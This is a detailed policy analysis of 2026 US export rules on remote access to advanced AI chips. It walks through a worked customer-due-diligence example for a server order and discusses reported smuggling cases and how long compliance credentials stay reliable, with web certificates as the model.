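Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has an order for 2,000 H200s from an operator in Dublin. It asks about the operator's tenants, and the operator replies that its contracts are confidential. BIS can then presume that the server maker knows the chips are going to a prohibited use. The server maker can press the operator to get its tenants' consent to disclosure, look for other evidence that settles the question, apply for a license, or turn down the order. If it ships the chips anyway, BIS can use that presumption against it in an investigation.

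The presumption burdens honest operators just as much. They may be unable to answer because privacy law prevents it, or because they never asked who owns their tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for data center capacity may not entitle the operator to this information. Many honest operators will have to ask their tenants for it before they can buy more chips.

Note 3 works less well when an operator lies. An operator that serves a Chinese company through a front can give the seller a list of harmless owners, and the seller's file will look complete. If nothing in the file seems wrong, the seller may truly lack knowledge.

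The standard is "sufficient information", which does not rule out a signed credential, although a seller would want to know who is liable if the credential is wrong. Even a perfect credential for every tenant would not be enough, because what the seller knows is judged at the time of each transaction. If a seller delivers 2,000 chips in March and another 2,000 in September, the March list of tenants is poor evidence for the second delivery. Even if the owners are the same, the operator may have signed new tenants or given existing ones more chips.

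### After the chips arrive

A seller that ships without a license must also tell the data center that BIS has to authorize any later change to the restricted use, and that the data center must follow the EAR's guidance on knowing its customers, according to National Law Review. After that, the responsibility is largely the data center's.

BIS does this by treating a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", the EAR's term for a change in who has an item, or what it is for, within one foreign country. The chips don't have to move. If the restricted-country tenant with 700 H200s asks for 60 more, the data center needs a license before it agrees. The license requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that bought them secondhand and had no part in the original export.

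A change of ownership can also make a tenant cross the threshold, even if it rents nothing new. Suppose the Toronto start-up is renting 800 H200s in Ireland when the Shanghai company buys 60 percent of the start-up. The start-up now has a Chinese parent, so the data center is providing 12.7 million TPP to a restricted-country company. The data center's bills and network traffic wouldn't show the sale, so the operator would have to hear about it from the start-up or find it in a register.

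Data centers that already served restricted-country companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license if they want to keep providing those companies a "significant volume" of compute. Applying by that date is not enough, so an operator still waiting for its license would have to cut off those tenants or risk what BIS calls "future export restrictions".

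BIS has not defined "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP. That helps an operator with one very large Chinese tenant, where a license is required on any reading, but an operator with several smaller ones still has to guess whether to count them together.

Chips already on their way on November 19 have a separate transition. Sellers may complete those shipments under the old rules within 30 days.

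### Five countries with a stricter rule

BIS went further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, requiring a license for advanced chips whatever their use. It considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone who isn't allowed to have them. The requirement applies regardless of the 12 million threshold. A Malaysian operator that wants one H200 server for a local hospital generally needs a license, even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

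BIS also decides these applications case by case, and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with American officials. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for companies the US has approved in advance.

Chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country license requirement if the seller reports each month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Johor without this license, but it still needs one under § 744.24 if it then rents too much of the site to restricted-country companies.

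This gives sellers a strong reason to identify the buyer's ultimate parent. A tenant's ultimate parent also determines whether it is a restricted-country company. This check is a good candidate for sharing because the result is the same for every seller and changes only when the company's ownership changes.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia has begun to act on its own, and its trade minister said in November that data centers will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

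Malaysia's announced plan to require disclosure of machines could help with smuggling. If a company imports 10,000 GPUs and its site draws enough power for only 4,000, officials would know to ask where the rest went. The plan would do little about remote access, because it doesn't require anyone to check customers, and a data center uses about the same power whether its tenants are from Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

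### What the rule leaves out

Section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Its largest omission is chips that stay in the United States, such as those shipped from a warehouse in California to a data center in Texas. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H200s in Texas, more than six times the threshold, and neither the seller nor the data center would need a license under this section. The data center would not have to collect the information in Note 3 either.

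A data center in Dublin therefore faces a stricter customer check than one in Dallas, although a Chinese customer can rent the same computing from either. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule for American cloud companies would have closed part of this gap, but it never became final. A foreign operator might reasonably complain that the existing rule drives its Chinese customers to American competitors.

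Without a duty to identify tenants, American officials may not know whom to watch. This limits one possible defense of the omission, which is that officials can watch a data center in Texas more easily than one abroad and order it to stop.

BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the company in Texas would not need a license under that control to copy its finished model to China. The repeal also ended the data center version of the Validated End-User program, which let BIS approve foreign data centers in advance, so each seller is left to make its own inquiries.

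The rule does not help find dangerous AI projects in general. Under § 744.24, a company with only French owners can rent 50,000 H200s in France without a license, as long as no restricted-country company benefits. The data center will have a record of who owns the company but no reason under this rule to ask what the company is training.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Ten months before it restricted rentals, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chip sales to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers applications to sell chips of the H200's class to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed it would refuse these applications, but since January 2026 it has considered them case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions.

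Several conditions protect American buyers. Under the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 600,000 of a chip for use in the United States, it could ship at most 300,000 to China and Macau. The seller must also show that its Chinese orders will not take manufacturing capacity away from American ones.

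The company that receives the chips must also use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. BIS evidently accepted that a Chinese buyer might rent out its H200s, and wanted some control over who rented them.

The January rule makes the buyer's customer checks a condition of the license that the seller already has to apply for. Under Note 3, by contrast, the seller collects the data center's checks to show that no license is needed. The January rule also requires the buyer to keep screening customers for as long as it rents out the chips, so a single check at the time of sale would not satisfy it.

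This promise is hard to verify. BIS has to rely on a company in China to turn away users whom the Chinese government may be happy to see served. American officials cannot easily inspect that company's records, and once the chips have arrived, the seller can do little to enforce the promise except refuse the next order.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The November rule is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

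In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the rule as a continuation of existing controls, meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around them. The rule's legal form mostly fits this description, because BIS generally requires licenses for moving chips or changing their use. The exception is that data centers already serving restricted-country companies must get a license to continue, even if no chip moves and no use changes. For changes of use, the dispute is over whether a chip that stays in its rack has been "transferred" when a different customer logs in.

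The press release also says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

The dispute over past business is more bitter. In the preamble, BIS claims that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips themselves, and that it always covered a restricted-country company remotely using more than half of a data center. BIS says sellers that read the control more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", which means reporting their own violations, normally in the hope of a smaller penalty. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. National Law Review goes further and treats the new reading as a retroactive ban on business that had appeared lawful.

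BIS has the weaker case here, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented compute and companies could point to published advice that computing services were outside the EAR. They would have had to guess that a 50 percent limit existed. BIS's reading of "for an entity" is still possible, since a data center built mainly to serve one Chinese company is in a sense built for it.

Some of the rule's future parts look more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. The duty to ask a foreign data center about its tenants before shipping new chips looks fairly safe, because governments have long licensed exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. The requirement that existing data centers get a license to keep serving existing tenants looks more vulnerable. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. If a court struck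 down only that requirement, Note 3 would still apply to every new sale, and an operator that wanted more chips would still have to explain who its customers were.

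## Checking a company for the first time

BIS expects sellers to know their customers but mostly lets sellers choose the method. A careful first check could follow nine steps, which combine the checks banks do with the questions that export rules add. The order matters because, for example, a seller can't screen the owners' names until it knows who the owners are.

| Step | Evidence that counts | A bad result |
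|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal entity | A register extract that the seller obtains itself | No entry, or a company that has dissolved |
| 2. Signatory | A listed director, or a board resolution | A signer who turns out to work for someone else |
| 3. Owners | Share registers for every layer, up to living people | A layer that nobody will document |
| 4. Headquarters | Where the managers work and the board decides | An address with no managers at it |
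| 5. Lists | Every name, with birth dates and company numbers | A match the seller cannot rule out |
| 6. Plausibility | A work plan, bank records, staff | Far more chips than the work needs, or unexplained money |
| 7. Site | A lease, a power contract, a visit | A warehouse or a shipping agent's address |
| 8. The customer's customers | Their names, owners and number of chips | A refusal to say |
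| 9. Decision | A dated record with reasons | A sale with questions still open |

Pandan Compute, a company invented for this example, is an 18-month-old Singapore firm with two shareholders. It asks an American server maker for 1,000 H200s in 125 servers. It wants 300 of the chips to train a language model for Malay and Indonesian, and plans to rent out the other 700. The server maker needs an export license for Singapore in any case, so it is checking Pandan to decide whether to apply and what to put in the application.

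### The company and the person who signs

The server maker looks Pandan up in Singapore's company register instead of relying on the certificate Pandan sent. The company number, founding date, address and directors all match the order form. Pandan is young, so it has few past accounts to look at, but its age is not a fault, since many GPU clouds are young.

Pandan's head of purchasing, who is not a director, signed the order. Pandan sends a board resolution that lets her sign contracts of up to $5 million, which is far too little for 125 servers. In one smuggling case, a purchase order priced 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At that price, about $280,000 each, Pandan's servers would cost about $35 million. The server maker asks for a new resolution and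 confirms it by phoning a director at a number it found independently.

A first-time check helped stop a large server order in 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, purportedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a license for export to China. He signed a certification that the servers were not going there, and later paid over $20 million in advance.

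The server company became suspicious when English asked it to copy two other men into an email about the compliance review. One man's company was in China, and nobody from the Thai company was copied, which the server company called "odd". The chipmaker then could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with 500 servers and a different Thai company, and failed again. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, and the charges remain unproven.

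Asking who the people on the email were, and then looking for the Thai customer independently, exposed the alleged scheme, which the signed certification had done nothing to reveal.

### Who owns the company

Pandan's founder, an engineer who lives in Singapore, owns 60 percent of the shares, and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the other 40 percent. The public can't look up shareholders there, so the server maker asks for a certified copy of the holding company's share register. A Singaporean businessman owns 70 percent of the holding company, and an investment fund in Shenzhen owns 30 percent.

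Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives each investor's share of Pandan:

- Businessman: 70% × 40% = 28%
- Shenzhen fund: 30% × 40% = 12%

The businessman's stake is above FinCEN's 25 percent threshold, so he is a beneficial owner, as is the founder. The fund's stake is below that, but the server maker records the fund anyway because BIS sets no minimum stake when it asks about owners in restricted countries.

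The server maker also reads the shareholders' agreement to see who has control. The holding company can veto Pandan's budget but can't choose most of the board or dismiss the founder, so it has influence but probably not control.

Verifying ownership is the weakest step of the check. A government register confirmed that Pandan exists, but almost everything the server maker knows about the holding company came from Pandan. If the businessman holds his shares on someone else's behalf, the share register won't show it. The server maker can ask for his passport and ask where his money came from, but it eventually has to decide whether to believe him.

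Public ownership registers would help, but the United States and the European Union have both scaled back their earlier plans. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a register at FinCEN that the public could not search. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the register covers only foreign companies registered to do business there.

EU law required member states to open their registers of companies' controllers to everyone until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement as too great an intrusion on privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", and member states had until July 2026 to adopt the access rules. A company about to do business with another can qualify if it wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A server maker might get access on that ground, but the directive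 was not written with export controls in mind. Singapore also collects the names of companies' controllers, but only public agencies can search them.

Even a complete and honest list of shareholders can leave out important relationships with lenders and customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In December 2025 Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion. The Financial Times reported that subsidiaries of the Chinese company Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money in June 2024, and that Alibaba was its largest customer (both reported in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*).

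These reports could all be true. A lender or a dominant customer may have more influence than a shareholder, and neither appears in a share register. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, but that their joint statement announced no charges.

### Headquarters, lists and the Affiliates Rule

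Pandan's registered address belongs to a firm that provides addresses to hundreds of companies. This is common, and it doesn't show where Pandan has its headquarters. The server maker asks where the managers work, where the board meets and who approves large contracts. Pandan has an office lease in Singapore, eleven employees on a local payroll, and board minutes that record meetings there. The server maker concludes that the headquarters is in Singapore. It would have concluded otherwise if the staff in Singapore had to send every contract to Shenzhen for approval.

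The server maker then screens Pandan, its directors, signatory and owners, which means comparing their names with government lists of restricted parties. It adds the lender, shipping agent, data center operator and tenants as it learns their names. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises sellers to consult the Treasury and State Departments' lists as well as its own. The founder has the same name as a man under US sanctions, but her date of birth and passport number are different, so the server maker clears the match and records why.

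Screening only finds names that are on a list, and a listed company can own an unlisted one. BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. Control without ownership doesn't trigger the rule. It covers parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, and some parties under Treasury sanctions. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS adds listed owners' stakes together, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 percent reach the threshold.

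If the Shenzhen fund were on the Entity List, its 30 percent stake in the holding company would not trigger the rule. If the fund raised that stake to 50 percent, the rule would cover the holding company but not Pandan, because the holding company owns only 40 percent of Pandan. If the holding company then raised its stake in Pandan to 50 percent, the rule would cover Pandan too, although the fund's indirect share of Pandan would be only 50% × 50% = 25%. A seller therefore has to apply the test at each layer instead of multiplying the percentages.

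BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, the new end date of the truce. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. The Treasury's own 50 percent rule for sanctioned parties applies in the meantime, according to National Law Review.

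When the Affiliates Rule is in force, it adds a warning called Red Flag 29. A seller that knows a listed party has a stake in the customer, but can't find out how large it is, must settle the question, get a license or confirm that an exception applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) claims that this duty continues during the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the suspension's coverage of Part 732 of the EAR, which contains BIS's list of red flags. A careful seller would ask about the stake anyway, since the older guidance also treats an unexplained stake held by a listed party as suspicious.

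*Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (Mondaq, 2026) says the Affiliates Rule also uses strict liability, so a seller could violate it without knowing about the stake. Ignorance might reduce the penalty but would not be a complete defense. If the rule returns in its present form, sellers will face the strictest standard when checking ownership, the step where they have the weakest evidence.

### Whether the order makes sense

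The server maker now compares the order with what Pandan says it will do. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Pandan plans to train a model with 8 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 2 trillion tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). Training will take 9.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If Pandan's 300 H200s run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they will need about nine days. Even if trial runs quadruple the total, the project would take less than six weeks.

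Pandan therefore doesn't need 300 chips for years to train one model. There could be an innocent explanation, and the founder says she will rent out those chips between training runs. But tenants could then sometimes use all 1,000 chips instead of 700, which changes the answer to a later question.

The staffing is more convincing. Eleven people is a small staff for a company spending $35 million, but four of them have run GPU clusters before, and the data center operator will do the repairs.

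Pandan's funding takes longer to explain because only $9 million came from its shareholders, and the other $26 million is an advance payment from a future tenant. Cloud companies sometimes finance machines this way, but the server maker now needs to know who the tenant is. Prosecutors cited odd payments in an August 2025 case against two people in California who allegedly sent chips to China through shipping agents in Malaysia and Singapore. Today Headline's *Chinese nationals arrested for allegedly shipping AI chips to China* reports that their company received money from China and Hong Kong, but never from the Malaysian or Singaporean recipients.

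### Where the servers go

Pandan says it will put the servers in a rented hall in Singapore. They will draw about 1.3 megawatts, and the lease provides 1.5, so the hall has enough power. The server maker calls the data center operator, which confirms the lease but can't take deliveries until February. Pandan had asked for delivery in December to a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others. The server maker insists on waiting until February and delivering to the hall instead.

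On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The manufacturers had allegedly received documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, where sales needed no license at the time. The Los Angeles Times reports that a packing list showed 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China.

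If the charges are true, the end-user check failed. The packing list accurately recorded the first destination, but nobody at the manufacturer had confirmed that a customer in Malaysia was installing the machines. Investigators built the case from emails and bank records, including records of more than $176 million that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Lui's firm in 2024. A manufacturer would not normally see those payments, but it could have asked its buyer who was paying for the servers.

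A site visit is better evidence than a shipping document, but even visits can fail. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, with diverting the American manufacturer's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* names the manufacturer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the manufacturer's compliance staff had been told that a Southeast Asian company was the end user. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

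The manufacturer inspected the buyer's storage sites. The defendants allegedly filled the sites with thousands of non-working replicas for the inspectors to count, then reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas, and investigators obtained the group's messages. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious.

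The server maker in Pandan's case should visit after installation rather than rely on a count of boxes in a warehouse. It should ask the operator to switch machines on, then compare the serial numbers read from the running chips with its own sales records. This would take a day or two for 125 servers, but would show only where the machines are on the day of the visit.

### How BIS checks a site

The government inspection in the Super Micro case was what BIS calls an end-use check. BIS may carry one out before it grants a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. According to Diaz Trade Law, the US embassy or the host government contacts the company and names the transactions in question. An export control officer then asks for invoices, air waybills and customs declarations, talks to someone who knows the deal, and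 asks to see the goods or proof of what happened to them. BIS can also check sales that needed no license.

BIS staff rate the result favorable, unfavorable or unverified. An unverified result means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company had moved or the host government didn't cooperate. BIS can then put the company on its Unverified List, even without evidence of a violation. A listed company can't receive goods under a license exception, and must sign a statement before it receives goods that need no license. Axelrod (2023), then in charge of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that a host government that prevents a check gets 60 days to allow it before BIS may list the company. If the government still hasn't allowed the check after another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the stricter Entity List.

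These checks are useful but rare. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before a license decision. Its export control officers abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, or roughly one officer for every 135 checks they did that year. BIS has since asked Congress for money to send 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

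Follow-up has also been poor. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), China and Hong Kong received about 9.3 million US exports of all kinds from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 for a check after shipment, or about one in 14,600. Of those checks, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. In 13 cases with bad results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its internal watch list, though it has since followed up on them.

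BIS targets risky shipments, so the chance of a visit for a large order of AI chips is higher than these numbers. But a seller can't treat the lack of a complaint from BIS as a sign that its customer is honest, because in most cases nobody from the government will have checked.

### Who the customer's customers are

Pandan at first declines to name its tenants, because their contracts are confidential. The server maker explains that it can't go ahead without the names, and Pandan gets permission to share them. A hospital group in Jakarta wants 60 chips, a Singapore bank wants 40, and a game studio in Singapore wants 600. The studio also provided the $26 million advance.

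The server maker has Pandan repeat the earlier steps for each tenant. The bank and the hospital group raise no concerns. The Singapore register lists a company in Hangzhou as the studio's only shareholder, so the studio is a restricted-country company under the export rules. Its 600 chips are below the 12 million TPP threshold, but they make up 60 percent of Pandan's compute. BIS might therefore treat the studio as the main remote user of a data center, which would require a license under the older control as well.

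None of this was visible in Pandan's own ownership. A tenant that was paying for most of the servers mattered much more than the Shenzhen fund's 12 percent stake, which had looked like the obvious concern.

The server maker also asks what the studio will do with the chips and whether it will let anyone else use them. The studio says it will generate artwork and dialogue for its own games. Pandan can write that into the contract and watch for use that looks like large-scale training, but it can't see what the studio is computing.

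### The decision

A seller can accept an order, accept it with conditions, hold it until someone answers an open question, apply for a license, or refuse. The person who decides should not earn a commission on the sale. Even this may not be enough, since the Super Micro charges allege that a board member helped deceive the company's compliance staff. For a $35 million order, it would be sensible for a second person to read the evidence as well as the summary.

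The server maker decides to apply for a license and to name the studio and its Hangzhou parent in the application. Pandan could keep them out of the application by dropping the studio, but it would lose about three-quarters of its money for the servers, and the server maker would have to check whoever replaced the studio. If BIS refuses the license, the sale cannot go ahead.

The file lists each question, the evidence, who obtained it and when, and the reasons for the decision. It includes the matches the server maker ruled out and the answers Pandan changed. The EAR requires sellers to keep their records for five years. Individuals' names matter as much as company names, because a person whose order fails may come back with another company, as English allegedly did within months.

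A refusal also has to cover related companies, or list the ones it exempts. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. If so, the permission should be on file with the refusal, where the next salesperson will see it.

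If BIS grants the license, the contract will require Pandan to cooperate with end-use checks, get written consent before moving or reselling the servers, and report new owners and tenants. The server maker schedules its next review for the week before the February delivery. It will screen the names again, ask for the current tenant list, and confirm that the hall is ready before the servers ship.

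## Which findings can be reused, and for how long

If Pandan orders more chips next year from a different server maker, much of the first check will still be accurate. Pandan's company number will be the same and its founder will probably still own 60 percent, but its tenants may all have changed.

Whether the new seller can reuse a finding depends on how fast the underlying fact changes and whether the finding describes the customer or the deal. Pandan's date of incorporation is the same for every seller, but the number of chips it wants is specific to one order, so even an accurate figure is little use to the next seller.

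The table sorts the findings of a careful check this way. Export rules set no time limits for reusing findings, so the periods in the table are suggested starting points for an ordinary customer that has agreed to report changes promptly.

| Finding | Describes | Can another seller reuse it? | What should trigger a fresh check | How long it might stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Customer | Yes | New name, merger, dissolution | One year |
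| Signatory | Customer | Yes, up to the stated spending limit | Departure, withdrawn authority, a larger order | One year |
| Ownership | Customer | Yes, if it shows every layer | Share sale, new investor, new shareholders' agreement | 90 days |
| Headquarters | Customer | Yes | New parent, or the managers or board move | 90 days |
| List screening | Customer, against lists that change | No, but the names to screen can be reused | Every transaction and every list update | The same day |
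| Security practices | Customer | Partly, for the sites and systems examined | Break-in, new site, new access system | One year |
| End use | Deal | No | New contract, or use that doesn't fit the stated purpose | That contract |
| Quantity | Deal | No | Every order or expansion | That order |
| Location | Deal | No, but proof of a lease can help | Delivery, move, resale | Until the chips move |
| Downstream customers | Deal | Each one's identity, but not the list | New tenant, larger contract, new delivery | The day of the answer |

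The result of list screening can change even when the customer doesn't, because a government can add Pandan's lender to a list overnight. Most of the work in screening is finding out which names to compare, and a credential can carry those names. Comparing them with the current lists takes a computer a few seconds, so a seller gains almost nothing by reusing the old result.

A change in the law can also make a finding outdated. The Affiliates Rule is suspended through January 10, 2027. A credential issued in December 2026 to show that a customer's owners trigger no restrictions could be wrong on January 11, even if ownership hasn't changed. If the credential lists the owners and their percentages instead, the seller can apply the reinstated rule itself.

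Law firms also describe the November 2026 rule differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies that are merely located in a restricted country, while other firms describe a test based on headquarters and the ultimate parent. Sellers could use a credential under either reading if it records where a company has its offices, where its board meets and who its parent is.

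Reusing checks on downstream customers may save the most work. The Singapore bank that rents from Pandan might rent from five GPU clouds in all, each of which buys from several server makers, and every cloud and server maker could ask who owns the bank. If the bank had its own credential, it could give them all the same document. But credentials for Pandan's three known tenants can't show that Pandan has no other tenants, so the server maker still needs a current tenant list from Pandan.

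Little of the other information about a deal can be reused. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an acceptable use has changed since the chips were installed. The seller can compare new answers with old ones, but can't rely on the old ones instead.

### One customer, three clouds

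Quantity doesn't belong in the credential, because the threshold applies at each cloud separately rather than to the customer's total. Suppose the Toronto start-up now belongs to the Shanghai company and still rents 300 H100s from each of three clouds whose data centers are not linked. It rents 4.7 million TPP from each cloud, but its total of 14.2 million is more than the threshold allows at any one of them.

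The start-up can do this without lying. If it negotiates with all three clouds in the same week, each may ask how many chips it already rents, and it can truthfully answer "none" each time. A credential signed the week before would contain the same answer, and would be wrong as soon as the first contract began.

The issuer could instead put a limit in the credential, such as 700 chips across all clouds, but the start-up could still show it to three clouds and rent 700 chips from each. The limit would work only if every cloud recorded its rentals in a shared ledger and checked the ledger before signing a new rental. The clouds would then be enforcing the limit through the ledger, and the credential would add only a shared identifier for the customer.

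The same amount of compute can also have different legal consequences at different providers, because BIS's older control depends on the customer's share of a data center's compute. An issuer that examined only the start-up could not know that share.

### How many credentials would be out of date

Even a finding that describes the customer can be wrong by the time a seller relies on it. Suppose that 10 percent of customers a year have a material change, such as a new owner, at random times. Suppose also that credentials come up for renewal evenly through the year, and that the issuer catches every change at renewal. These assumptions are illustrative, and the real rate of change among compute customers could be quite different.

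On any given day, the one-year credentials in use are on average six months old, so roughly 5 percent of them should be out of date. The exact share is a little lower, because a company that changes twice still has only one outdated credential:

share out of date = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>) / rT

Here r is the number of changes per customer per year (0.1), and T is the credential's lifetime in years. If customers report every change within seven days and the issuer revokes the credential immediately, the share is at most about r × 7/365.

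| Arrangement | Share of credentials out of date |
|---|---|
| One-year credentials, no reporting | 4.8% |
| 90-day credentials, no reporting | 1.2% |
| Every change reported within seven days | About 0.2% |

Prompt reporting of changes appears to work better than a short credential lifetime, but it depends on customers' honesty. If customers conceal one change in ten, about 0.7 percent of one-year credentials are out of date, and about three-quarters of those belong to customers hiding a change. Cutting the lifetime to 90 days lowers the out-of-date share to about 0.3 percent, provided the issuer discovers the hidden changes at renewal.

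These percentages understate the risk, because a customer trying to evade the rules can choose when to change owners. It can pass the check and sell itself to a company in a restricted country the next day. A one-year credential would then be wrong for almost the whole year, compared with about half a year on average if the change came at a random time. Even a 90-day credential may last too long, since a customer with 10,000 H100s could finish a very large training run in about two months.

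The same trick is possible with website certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone could buy a web address, obtain a certificate valid for 13 months, and then return the address for a full refund. The next owner would not know that a stranger held a valid certificate for the site. Ma and colleagues found over 9 million cases from 2016 to 2023 in which an outsider could have abused an outdated certificate, but they could not measure how many people did.

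Counting credentials also gives every customer equal weight, but one outdated credential held by a company that rents 10,000 chips for a hidden owner matters far more than fifty held by small firms that forgot to report a new director.

### How web certificates limit reuse

Website certificates work much like the proposed credential. A company called a certificate authority checks the applicant and signs the certificate, and browsers then rely on it. The authority always checks that the applicant controls the domain. For some certificates, it also checks the organization behind the domain.

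The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, limits how old the authority's evidence may be when it signs. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set these limits:

| Certificate signed | Evidence of control of the domain | Evidence about the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 825 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 398 days |
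| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 10 days | 398 days |

Starting in October 2021, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC42v2* (2021) cut the reuse limit for evidence about domains to 398 days, but left the limit for evidence about organizations at 825 days.

The maximum lifetime of a certificate is also falling, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The evidence behind a certificate can be as old as the reuse limit plus the certificate's lifetime. Before March 2026, a browser could rely on a certificate whose domain evidence was 796 days old. From March 2029, the maximum will be 57 days for domain evidence but still 445 days for evidence about organizations.

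A compute credential that limited only its own lifetime could still contain old findings. For example, a credential valid for 90 days could include an ownership finding from the previous year. The issuer should therefore give the date of the evidence for each finding, and sellers should measure the finding's age from that date.

The CA/Browser Forum approved the schedule in April 2025. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. According to *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a certificate is accurate when the authority signs it and becomes less reliable as time passes. A shorter lifetime also limits the damage when an authority makes a mistake.

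The Forum also argued that revocation is not enough. Authorities don't revoke every bad certificate, or don't do it in time, and browsers can't always get a certificate's current status. Expiry works without anyone having to notice a problem. Getting the current status is easier for compute, because a seller with a few hundred customers can look up each credential before every sale, while a browser has to load a page in seconds. But the lookup doesn't help if the issuer never heard that the customer's circumstances had changed.

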